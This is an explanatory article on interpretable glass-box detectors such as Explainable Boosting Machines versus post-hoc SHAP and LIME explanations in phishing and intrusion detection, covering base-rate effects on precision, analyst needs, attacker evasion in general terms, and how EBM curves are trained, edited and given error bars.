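# Glass-Box Models and Post-Hoc Explanation in Security Detection

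## What is a glass-box detector, and how does it differ from explaining a black box?

In computer security, a detector is a classifier that scores an input, such as an email, a program file or a record of network traffic, as malicious or benign and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many detectors are now built with machine learning. Engineers collect examples that people or other tools have labelled, and a training algorithm fits a model that separates the malicious from the benign. The resulting model is often too complicated for anyone to follow. A glass-box detector is designed so that a person can read and check its computation. The alternative, called post-hoc explanation, is to keep the complicated model and add a separate method that explains its outputs. Both approaches give the person looking at an alarm a list of reasons, but in post-hoc explanation the reasons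 come from the added method rather than from the detector's own computation.

### From a message to an alarm

Suppose an employee receives an email that seems to come from a colleague in accounts. It reports a failed payment and asks her to confirm her card details through a link. Before a model can score the message, software turns it into features, which are measured quantities arranged like one row of a spreadsheet. Some features describe the wording, while others need records from outside the message. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses logs of how often employees had visited the linked site and which addresses had previously appeared with the sender's displayed name. Spearphishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person who has access the attacker wants. A feature can also measure something about the sending network,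 such as the share of its recent mail that turned out to be phishing.

The model combines the features into a score. In many models this is a log-odds score *s*, which can be positive or negative and which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts to a probability. A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5. If the payment email scores 1.2, its probability of being phishing is about 0.77. The detector raises an alarm if the score threshold is 1 but lets the email through if it is 2. The organisation can change the threshold without retraining the model, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

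### Counting the errors

How good a detector looks depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) counted just over 800,000 phishing emails and about 4 billion clean ones in the inboxes of thousands of organisations, over three separate months in 2020 and 2021. That is roughly 2 phishing emails in 10,000, though the true share was probably somewhat higher because the labels came from commercial detectors that looked only for phishing with links. Suppose a detector scans a million such emails, catches nine in ten of the phishing emails and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the clean ones.

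| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign | 1,000 | 998,800 | 999,800 |
| Total | 1,180 | 998,820 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 1,000 of 999,800, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, here 180 of 1,180, or about 15%. More than five in six alarms are therefore false, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of benign mail correctly.

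The arithmetic is general. If π is the share of malicious inputs, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

When π is tiny, the benign term dominates the denominator unless *F* is tiny too. On a test set that is half phishing, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. At a base rate of 2 in 10,000, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.018% for half its alarms to be real. Statisticians call the neglect of π the base-rate fallacy, and Stefan Axelsson introduced the idea to intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited his argument and put the false positive rates of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing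 and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious system commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. They only later traced the surplus to the base rate.

Ho and colleagues faced an even harder case. Nearly four years of mail at a large US national laboratory gave them 370 million emails with fewer than ten known spearphishing attacks. A false positive rate of 0.1% would have meant 370,000 false alarms, or about 260 a day, and they wanted no more than about ten a day. By contrast, Cloudflare, an internet company that also filters email, found that 5.6% of the messages it analysed in 2025 were malicious. At that share, the imaginary detector's precision would be 98%. A filter that faces raw incoming mail and one that checks what earlier filters let through can therefore have the same recall and false positive rate but very different precision.

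Accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, shows none of this. The detector in the table is 99.90% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, at 99.98%. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found unsuitable performance measures in a third of them.

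Researchers also report the AUC, the probability that a random malicious input scores above a random benign one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it is useful for comparing models because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false. If 1% of benign emails score above every phishing email and the other 99% score below every one, the AUC is 0.99. Yet any threshold low enough to catch even one phishing email also flags about 10,000 of every million benign emails, and precision can never exceed 2%.

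### Why hundreds of trees cannot be read

Many strong models for data in rows and columns consist of decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no tests. A tree might first test whether the linked site is less than a week old, then test the sender's address if so and the wording if not. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a number. A tree of five or six tests fits on an index card, and anyone can trace the payment email through it.

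One small tree makes a crude detector, so engineers combine many. Boosting starts with a constant score, fits a tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the score. It repeats the last two steps hundreds of times. The final score is the starting constant plus one leaf value from every tree. A random forest, the other common ensemble, trains its trees separately and combines their votes.

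Each step in this is easy to follow, but the total is still unreadable. In a model with 500 trees, each six tests deep, each tree has up to 64 leaves, which makes up to 32,000 in all. The payment email lands in one leaf per tree, so its score is the sum of 500 numbers, each of which can depend on six features. No single place in the model shows how much the age of the linked site contributed, because site age appears in many trees, above and below tests on other features. A young site may add a great deal to the score when the sender is unknown and almost nothing otherwise. Better graphics do not solve this problem. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, describe a visual tool that let malware analysts examine the individual paths of a random forest, but they judge that exploring about 100 trees at once made the model no easier to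 decipher.

A black-box model is one whose computation is too complex for a person to follow. Neural networks are black-box models, and so are many tree ensembles. Tree ensembles are hard to follow largely because each tree can mix several features. If every tree tested only one feature, all the trees for that feature would add up to a single curve that a person could plot and inspect. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is based on this fact.

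### Two routes to an explanation

A glass-box detector explains a decision by showing the computation that produced it. Suppose an additive model scored the payment email, starting from a constant of −4.0. A linked site first seen yesterday adds 3.1, a familiar name with a new address adds 1.8, the wording about payment adds 0.9, and a reputable sending network subtracts 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Nothing else goes into the score, so the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Short decision trees and linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, have the same property. But models of these types are not always interpretable. Nadeem and colleagues point to a decision tree presented as interpretable with no apparent limit on its size, and to studies that replaced feature names with integers, which made a readable model meaningless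 to its readers.

In the post-hoc approach, the engineer trains whatever model performs best and explains it afterwards. Some methods fit a simpler surrogate model that imitates the black box. Others, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, can score how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Most need only the ability to run the model, so they work on almost any detector, including neural networks that read raw text. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) describes a neural network that wrongly flagged a legitimate security alert as phishing, with a confidence of 0.59. Of the words LIME listed as mattering most, "your", "update", "security" and "secure" pushed the output towards phishing, and "official" pushed it away. The list makes the mistake understandable, since real phishing emails use the same words. But a separate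 procedure produced the list, so someone still has to check that it is faithful to the network.

Specialists disagree about which approach suits security. Nadeem and colleagues advocate interpretability by design, while Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* that a black box with post-hoc explanation is more appropriate for intrusion detection.

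### Who reads the explanations

The heaviest user is the analyst in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems and decides which alarms to investigate. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts at a US supercomputing centre with a nine-member security team, which received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Hand-written rules produced these alerts, so high alert volumes are not unique to machine learning. Of the alerts, 0.01% were connected to a successful attack and another 49% were benign triggers, which correctly matched a security event that had a legitimate business reason. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed analysts about such alarms and recommended tools that generate interpretable ones, partly to reduce burnout.

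An analyst needs a short reason, tied to something she can check within minutes. A correct verdict doesn't prove that she has one. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 analysts at a European centre were given six cases made from real alarms there and asked for a verdict and a justification. The verdicts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of the justifications named the actual cause. The sample is small, and the experiment did not test whether an explained detector would have improved the justifications. One case also shows a limit of any model explanation. Its alarms came from a vulnerability scan that the organisation had scheduled itself. A faithful explanation of the score would have correctly pointed to the burst of connections, but the analyst would still have had to look up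 the machine in the asset database to learn that it was the company's own scanner.

The engineer who builds and debugs the model wants to know how it behaves across all inputs and whether it has learned the wrong lesson. Arp and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector trained on attacks that came largely from one region of the network. The model may learn to recognize that range of addresses instead of any pattern of attack, and so score well in the laboratory but fail elsewhere. They found spurious correlations of this sort in 20% of the papers they examined, and observe that these often go undiscovered when machine learning is applied as a black box. The reasons for a single alarm might expose such a flaw by luck, but the engineer is much more likely to find it by viewing the entire model.

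An employee warned about a payment email needs a sentence in ordinary language about that message, such as that the link leads somewhere other than the address it displays. She has no interest in the model itself. Greco, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Phishing Defenses*, found that fewer people clicked through when warnings included explanations. They add that emails flagged by mistake may call for simpler warnings, without an explanation. Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, ran a controlled experiment on using language models to write the explanations.

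Despite this attention to readers, only 14% of the work that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed included a user study, and those studies had a median of eight participants.

### An opponent who adapts

Security differs from most prediction tasks because some of the inputs come from people who want the detector to be wrong and who respond to what it does. A phisher whose messages stop arriving, for example, will change them. Evasion means changing a malicious input so that the detector classifies it as benign, while keeping the input's malicious function. Stripping a phishing email of its pretext and link might get it past every filter, but this would not count as evasion because the email could no longer be used to steal anything.

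Luo and colleagues found that the networks sending mostly phishing changed from month to month, and they infer that some attackers switch networks to avoid detection. More than a third of the phishing came from highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, which a detector cannot block without also blocking a lot of legitimate mail. Some features are also easier for attackers to change than others. Rewording a message takes very little effort, but a long record of visits to a website from inside the target organisation is hard to fake. Arp and colleagues note that a model relying on only a few features may be easier to evade than a properly regularised one designed with security in mind.

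Models are usually tested on examples held back from their training data, but this cannot measure how well a detector resists evasion. Those examples predate the detector, so none of them is a response to it. Biggio points out in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* that testers must simulate evasion against the specific system they have built.

Security papers often use "black-box attack" to mean an attack in which the attacker sees only the detector's outputs, such as which messages got through. "Query-only attack" is a clearer name, because the term describes the attacker's access, not whether the model is readable. An attacker can mount a query-only attack on an EBM without seeing any of its curves. A neural network is still a black-box model even if the attacker has a complete copy, because having the weights does not make them intelligible.

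## How does an Explainable Boosting Machine learn and explain a decision?

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) scores an input by looking up one number for each feature and adding the numbers together. It is a generalized additive model (GAM), which means that its score is a constant plus one learned function of each feature. It can also include some functions of two features. In symbols,

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

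Here *y* is the label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, so its expected value E[*y*] for an input with the given features is the probability *p* that the input is malicious. The link function *g*, the inverse of the logistic function, converts *p* into the log-odds score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The constant *b*₀ is the same for every input. The value of feature *j*, such as the number of links in an email, is *x*ⱼ. Each feature has a shape function *f*ⱼ, a learned curve that gives the feature's contribution to the score at each value. Each pair term *f*ᵢⱼ is a learned table whose contribution depends on both features *i* and *j*, and the model has pair terms only for the pairs selected during training.

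### Scoring one email

Suppose an email links to a site whose domain, its registered name, is two days old. The link's web address contains a well-known brand name and is 96 characters long, and the message has seven links. An EBM might score it like this:

| Term | This email | Contribution | Score so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Domain age | 2 days | +2.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
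| Brand name in the address | yes | +0.9 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Address length | 96 characters | +0.7 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Number of links | 7 | +0.4 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Pair: domain age and brand name | recent, yes | +0.5 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

The pair term raises the score from 1.2 to 1.7, and the probability from 0.77 to 0.85. A brand name in the address of an old site often means that the site belongs to the brand, while the same name on a two-day-old site suggests an impostor, so the combination warrants a higher score than the two separate terms give it. If the alarm threshold were 1.5, this email would raise an alarm only with the pair term included.

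The contributions add up in log-odds, so each one multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A contribution of 2.2 multiplies them by e^2.2, or about 9, whatever else the email contains. Its effect on the probability, however, depends on the rest of the email. The pair term's 0.5 adds eight percentage points here, but it would raise the probability only from 5% to 8% for an email that otherwise scored −3.0.

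### From straight lines to boosted trees

Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight. If 50 extra characters in an address add 0.3 to the score, the next 50 must also add 0.3. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) removes this restriction by replacing each fixed weight with a smooth function of the feature, fitted to the data. The paper estimates these functions with a scatterplot smoother, which draws a smooth curve through a cloud of points.

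Statisticians later often fitted the curves with splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) compared splines with small decision trees on a dozen datasets. The best method boosted trees of two to four leaves, averaging many of them at every step, and reduced error by 3 to 5% on average compared with the spline models. A tree can represent a sudden jump in risk, which a spline tends to smooth away. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) found this in hospital data, where splines followed the broad trends but missed finer detail in the curves for age and temperature.

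*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) next added pair terms. Microsoft then released a fast version of the combined method, called the Explainable Boosting Machine, in a free Python package that *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes.

### Training the curves

Training starts with binning, which divides each numeric feature's range into intervals, or bins, that hold roughly equal numbers of training examples. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page gives a default limit of 1,024 bins per feature. Missing values have their own bin, so a detector can learn how a missing value should affect its score. For example, a linked site with no registration record has no domain age.

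The algorithm then grows a small tree on one feature. For example, if 50 of 1,000 training emails are phishing, the model can start by giving each email a phishing probability of 0.05. Each email's residual is its label minus its current probability, which is 0.95 for a phishing email and −0.05 for a clean one. A tree on domain age with two leaves, the current default number, makes one cut at the age that best separates high residuals from low ones. If the cut is at 30 days and 60 emails fall below it, half of them phishing, the residuals of those 60 emails sum to 27. In the classification algorithm that Lou and colleagues used in 2012, the leaf's value is this sum divided by the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the same emails, which is 2.85 here, giving about 9.5 in log-odds.

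A step of that size would badly overshoot, so the algorithm multiplies it by a low learning rate. At the default rate for classification, 0.015, the contribution of a domain younger than 30 days rises by 0.14. The same calculation for the other 940 emails lowers the contribution of older domains by 0.009. The algorithm then recalculates every residual and grows a tree on the next feature, perhaps address length. After it has visited every feature, it starts another round with domain age. Each tree can use only one feature, so the model cannot learn combinations of features at this stage.

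Cycling through the features matters when they overlap. If domain age were boosted to completion first, it would absorb every pattern it shares with the other features. With tiny steps taken in rotation, the order of the features makes almost no difference. However, the software no longer follows a strict rotation by default. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, since February 2024 it has mixed in greedy steps, which boost whichever feature currently offers the largest gain, and this can change the learned curves. Published descriptions of EBMs as purely round-robin learners are therefore slightly out of date. Training stops when further rounds no longer reduce the error on held-out examples, which make up 15% of the data by default.

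By the end of training, there may be thousands of trees for domain age alone, but since they all test the same feature, the software can add up their outputs in each bin. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021) show this merging as part of every boosting step in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*. The result is a lookup table with one number per bin, and the shape function is a plot of that table.

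By default, the software repeats the whole procedure 14 times on different random portions of the training data and averages the resulting tables. This method, called bagging, smooths out jumps that depend on a few examples, and the differences between the repetitions provide error bars for the curves.

The last step is centring, which subtracts each table's average contribution from its entries and adds it to the constant. Suppose the brand-name table is +1.0 for addresses that contain a brand name and 0 for those that do not, and one training email in ten has such an address. The average contribution is 0.1, so the entries become +0.9 and −0.1, and the constant rises by 0.1. No email's score changes, but a positive contribution now means that the feature makes this email more suspicious than the average training email, and a negative one means less suspicious.

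After centring, the constant reflects the overall share of malicious examples in the training data. A constant of −3.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.047, so roughly one in twenty of the example model's training emails was probably phishing. In the inboxes described earlier, the share was about 2 in 10,000. An engineer can correct for the difference by adding the change in log-odds to the constant. Going from 5% to 0.02% means subtracting about 5.6, which gives the email that scored 1.2 a probability of about 1%. The correction assumes that phishing emails look the same in the training data as in real inboxes, and that clean emails do too. It doesn't change the ranking of emails, and the engineer can shift the threshold by the same amount, but a probability of 0.77 from an uncorrected model doesn't mean that a real message has a 77% chance of being phishing.

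### Choosing the pairs

Two features interact when no sum of separate curves can reproduce their joint effect on the score. Lou and colleagues illustrate this with the function log(*x*₁²*x*₃) + *x*₂*x*₃. Only *x*₂ and *x*₃ interact, because the logarithm, despite multiplying *x*₁² by *x*₃ inside it, equals 2 log *x*₁ + log *x*₃, a sum of separate curves. For the same reason, a recent domain and a brand name can each multiply the odds of phishing without the EBM in the example needing a pair term. It needs one only if the two together multiply the odds by more or less than the product of their separate factors.

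A model with 100 features has 4,950 possible feature pairs, and fitting a full table for each would take too long. Lou and colleagues therefore designed a quick screening method, FAST, which starts after the single-feature curves are complete and works on the residuals they leave. For each pair, it makes one cut on each feature, which divides the examples into four groups, such as recent domains with a brand name and old domains without one. It predicts the average residual in each group and measures the remaining error. It repeats this for every combination of cuts and uses the best result as the pair's strength. FAST stores running totals in advance so that it can evaluate each combination without going back through the data. On a test with 10,000 examples, it ranked all the pairs in about ten seconds, including the time to build the additive model, while the most accurate alternative took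 almost a week.

The engineer chooses how many of the top pairs to keep or accepts the default. The algorithm then freezes the single-feature curves and boosts the chosen pairs in the same gradual way, using small trees that can split on both features. It fits these trees to the residuals, so the pair table contains only what the curves could not express. Because the curves are frozen, the other contributions in the example don't change when the pair term adds its 0.5.

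Screening can rank pairs incorrectly. In tests on artificial data with 100 features, Lou and colleagues found that FAST needed at least a million examples to rank the true pairs reasonably well, with an average precision above 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlated features can also produce false pairs. If domain age truly interacts with the brand name, the age of the site's security certificate, which tends to track domain age, will seem to interact with the brand name too. When the researchers deliberately created such a false pair, its weight shrank quickly as boosting went on, because the true pair explained the residuals better. A false pair can therefore pass the screening without having much influence on the final scores.

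### From the tables to an explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all inputs, and a local explanation describes one decision. In an EBM, both come from the same numbers. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* gives the example of a small model that predicts a quantity from a country and a number. The model's constant is 450, the country table holds 84.55 for Fiji, and the number table holds 15.45 for values around 8. The prediction for Fiji and 8 is the sum, 550. The global graphs plot exactly these table entries, and the bar chart for the single prediction shows the same two entries.

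The phishing detector's global explanation is a set of plots, one per term. The domain-age plot might be high for the first few weeks, then fall and level off below zero. To explain the example email, the software looks up the domain's age, two days, on that plot and gets +2.2. It does the same for the other terms and sorts the values by size, which gives a faithful explanation.

A feature can still look minor in the global view and important in the explanation of a single email. The brand-name table contributes +0.9 for a tenth of the training emails and −0.1 for the rest, so its average absolute contribution is only 0.18. It would look minor in a global ranking, but it is the second-largest reason for suspicion in the example email. An engineer who dropped low-ranked features to simplify the model might remove one that matters a great deal for detecting a small group of attacks.

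A local explanation is also complete only if it includes every term. An alarm screen with room for two reasons would show domain age and the brand name, which together account for 3.1 of the 4.2 points from the four features. Combining the remaining terms into a single "all other terms" bar would keep the display short while still accounting for every term.

### Finding and editing a suspicious curve

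The best-known example of repairing a model of this kind comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A rule-based model learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using it to send asthmatics home would have been dangerous. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had surely learned the same pattern. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

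Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on data from the same project, which covered 14,199 patients. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the pattern was visible in a single plot. The researchers point out that an expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The plots also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to be protective, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever recorded the data had entered every normal value as zero.

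A detector can learn such errors from the way its training data was collected. Suppose the clean emails came from a source that recorded only the home page of each linked site, while the phishing emails kept the full addresses. The curve for address length would then rise steeply for reasons unrelated to phishing. An engineer who noticed the rise and traced its cause could set the curve to zero. In the example, without the pair term, the score would drop by 0.7, to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62. She could also calculate the effect on every other email before deploying the change.

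InterpretML provides functions that delete a term, scale it or force its curve to move in only one direction. These edits have some pitfalls:

- An edit to a curve leaves the pair terms alone. Setting the brand-name curve to zero would remove 0.9 from the example email's score, but the pair table would still add 0.5 because of the brand name.
- Retraining can bring the problem back. If the engineer deletes address length and fits the model again, a correlated feature, such as the number of slashes in the address, may take over the same false pattern. InterpretML gives a similar reason for imposing one-directional curves after training instead of during it.
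- The data may offer no guidance on the right replacement. The pneumonia records could not show how asthmatics would have fared without intensive care, so an expert redrawing that curve has to supply the answer from other knowledge.

### How certain is a curve?

A curve can look just as definite where three training emails support it as where thousands do. Error bars from bagging help show where a curve has little data behind it. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk dropped after age 100, but few patients were that old and the error bars there were wide, so Caruana and colleagues treated the drop as probably false. They also caution that bagging underestimates how much the predictions of complex models vary.

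*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) develops mathematically justified confidence intervals for a model's feature curves. Ordinary boosting keeps adding trees, and there is no general theory of how the resulting sum behaves, so the method keeps a running average instead. After round *b*, a feature's new curve is (*b* − 1)/*b* times the old curve plus λ/*b* times the latest tree, where λ is the learning rate. Each tree therefore matters less as training continues, and the curve converges to a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Under certain assumptions about the trees and the data, the error in such a sum approaches a normal distribution, and the spread of that distribution gives a confidence interval for each point on the curve. The calculation uses the bins instead of the individual examples, so the time to compute an interval does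 not grow with the size of the dataset.

The researchers compared the new method with the usual bootstrap, which retrains the model on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the results differ. In simulations with 1,000 examples and between 5 and 20 features, bootstrap intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% had an actual coverage of only 29% to 51%, while a version of the new method achieved about 95%. These figures are for the whole model's output, so they do not directly measure how far the bars around a single curve fall short of their nominal coverage.

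In the simulations, the new intervals had proper coverage but were five to seven times as wide. The modified model's predictions were also less accurate, with a typical error of 0.66 against 0.51 for an ordinary EBM at 5 features and 1.00 against 0.58 at 20. On real data, the accuracy gap nearly vanished on three of four datasets, and the modified model trained at least ten times faster on all four. The theory covers only numerical outcomes with constant noise. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes and pair terms that share a feature to later work. Someone building a phishing detector therefore still has to rely on bagging for error bars, and has good reason to assume they are too narrow.

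### Where readability runs out

When features are correlated, the data cannot determine how the model should divide credit among them. If every linked site's certificate were exactly as old as its domain, a model that gives +2.2 to a recent domain and nothing to a recent certificate would produce the same scores as one that gives +1.1 to each. An analyst would see one strong reason in the first model and two moderate ones in the second. Both explanations are faithful to their models, but neither shows how much domain age matters in the world. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the other features' curves. Different fitting methods can also produce equally accurate GAMs with different curves.

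Pair terms are harder to read than curves, and a model can have many of them. InterpretML now selects three pairs per feature by default for classification, so a detector with 30 features has 90 pair tables and 30 curves. Each table can have 64 bins on each side, or 4,096 cells, shown as a coloured heat map. A typical feature appears in six tables, and a reader has to combine all of them with its curve to see what the feature does. The division between curve and table is also partly arbitrary. An engineer could add 0.3 to every recent-domain cell in a pair table and subtract 0.3 from the recent-domain part of the curve without changing any score. According to InterpretML's guidance, too many pairs make a model less interpretable, and it can help to start with more than one wants and drop the least important.

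A model can have too many features to inspect even when each term is simple. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. They presented the six largest contributions for each of three patients instead of trying to examine the whole model. For the patient at highest risk, with a predicted probability of 0.93, those six add up to about 1.5 points. Raising a patient from the average readmission rate of 9% to 93% takes almost 5 points, so the six terms account for less than a third of the difference. They report that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a given patient, which is still far more than an analyst can check while handling an alarm.

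Many security detectors use large numbers of yes-or-no features. A malware detector may have one for each system function a program could call, and an email filter may have one for each word. The shape function of a yes-or-no feature is two numbers, so an EBM with only these features and no pair terms has the same form as logistic regression and gains nothing from its flexible curves. Pair terms could add flexibility, but 10,000 features make about 50 million pairs, and FAST performs poorly when there are fewer examples than pairs. EBMs are much better suited to a few dozen measured quantities, such as the age of a domain or the length of an address, because the curves are informative and a person can inspect them all.

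## How do SHAP and LIME explain a black-box detector, and what do they miss?

LIME and SHAP both alter an input many times, record the detector's score for each altered version, and use those scores to calculate a number for each feature. They choose and weight the altered versions differently, so their numbers have different meanings. An analyst who overlooks this can easily reach a wrong conclusion about how the score would change if a feature were missing.

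### How LIME works

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model that imitates the black box near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. For a text classifier and one email, it works like this:

1. Treat each distinct word in the email as a switch that is on.
2. Make several thousand copies of the email, switching off (deleting) a random set of words in each.
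3. Run the detector on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. A copy missing two words then counts for more than one missing forty.
5. Choose a small number of words, and fit a linear model of the outputs on those words by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the explanation.

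Explaining one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, using 5,000 copies.

Explanations like this can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

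If the detector is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that imitates it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. The explanation also depends on the random choice of copies and on the width σ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that these explanations have several sources of uncertainty, which a list of coefficients alone does not show.

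### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between an email's score and the average score of all emails, and divides it among the email's features. Suppose someone estimates the score while learning the features one at a time. She starts from the average, changes her estimate when she learns the domain age, changes it again when she learns that the address contains a brand name, and reaches the actual score once she knows every feature. The size of each change can depend on the order in which she learns the features, so SHAP gives each feature its average change over all possible orders.

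The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *M* is the number of features. The value function *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of all *M* features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

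Most detectors cannot run with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps from a background dataset, such as a sample of the training emails, and averages the resulting scores. Interventional SHAP takes the missing features from any background email, whatever the known features are, while conditional SHAP averages only over emails that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but suggested assuming independence to simplify the calculation. That assumption gives the interventional version, which their widely used Kernel SHAP software computes.

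Lundberg and Lee also proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties together:

- Local accuracy: the values and the average score add up to the model's score.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every context, the feature's value does not fall.

LIME's usual weights do not guarantee local accuracy or consistency. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression but gives a copy with *k* of the *M* features present a weight of (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) *k* (*M* − *k*)], where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *M*. With these weights, the regression produces Shapley values. The weights are highest for copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features, so a copy with one feature left counts as much as a copy with one removed. SHAP therefore does not describe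 how the detector behaves close to the input.

### Exact values for trees, estimates for other models

With 30 features there are about a billion sets *S*, and each requires an average over the background data. SHAP values can be computed faster for tree ensembles because each leaf depends only on the few features tested on the way to it, and the SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the individual trees' values. *TreeSHAP*, the algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), takes time proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in any tree and *D* the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, *TLD*² is about 1.2 million.

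The original TreeSHAP handles an absent feature by following both branches of any test on it and weighting them by how many training examples took each, so its attributions depend on how the tree is arranged. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that compute the same function but receive different feature rankings. An analyst could therefore see different top reasons from two detectors that give every email the same score.

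Interventional TreeSHAP, a later variant, avoids this problem. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that the method compares the input with one background example at a time. Each path to a leaf then acts as an "and" condition on a few features, and the Shapley formula for such a condition is short. Doubling the size of the background dataset doubles the running time and halves the variance of the error.

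For neural networks, Kernel SHAP usually has to sample sets of features, which introduces random error. This may be unavoidable in general. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that computing interventional SHAP is NP-hard for a common type of recurrent network, even with independent features. A fast exact algorithm for all such networks would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

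### SHAP recovers an additive model

For a GAM without pair terms, interventional SHAP returns the model's own centred shape functions, however the features are correlated. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) proves a more general theorem, but this case takes only a few steps. The model's score is *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ). When feature *i* is absent, SHAP replaces *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) with its background average, E[*f*ᵢ]. Adding the feature therefore changes the expected score by *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − E[*f*ᵢ], whichever features are already known. The Shapley value is an average of these identical changes, so it equals the height of the centred curve at *x*ᵢ.

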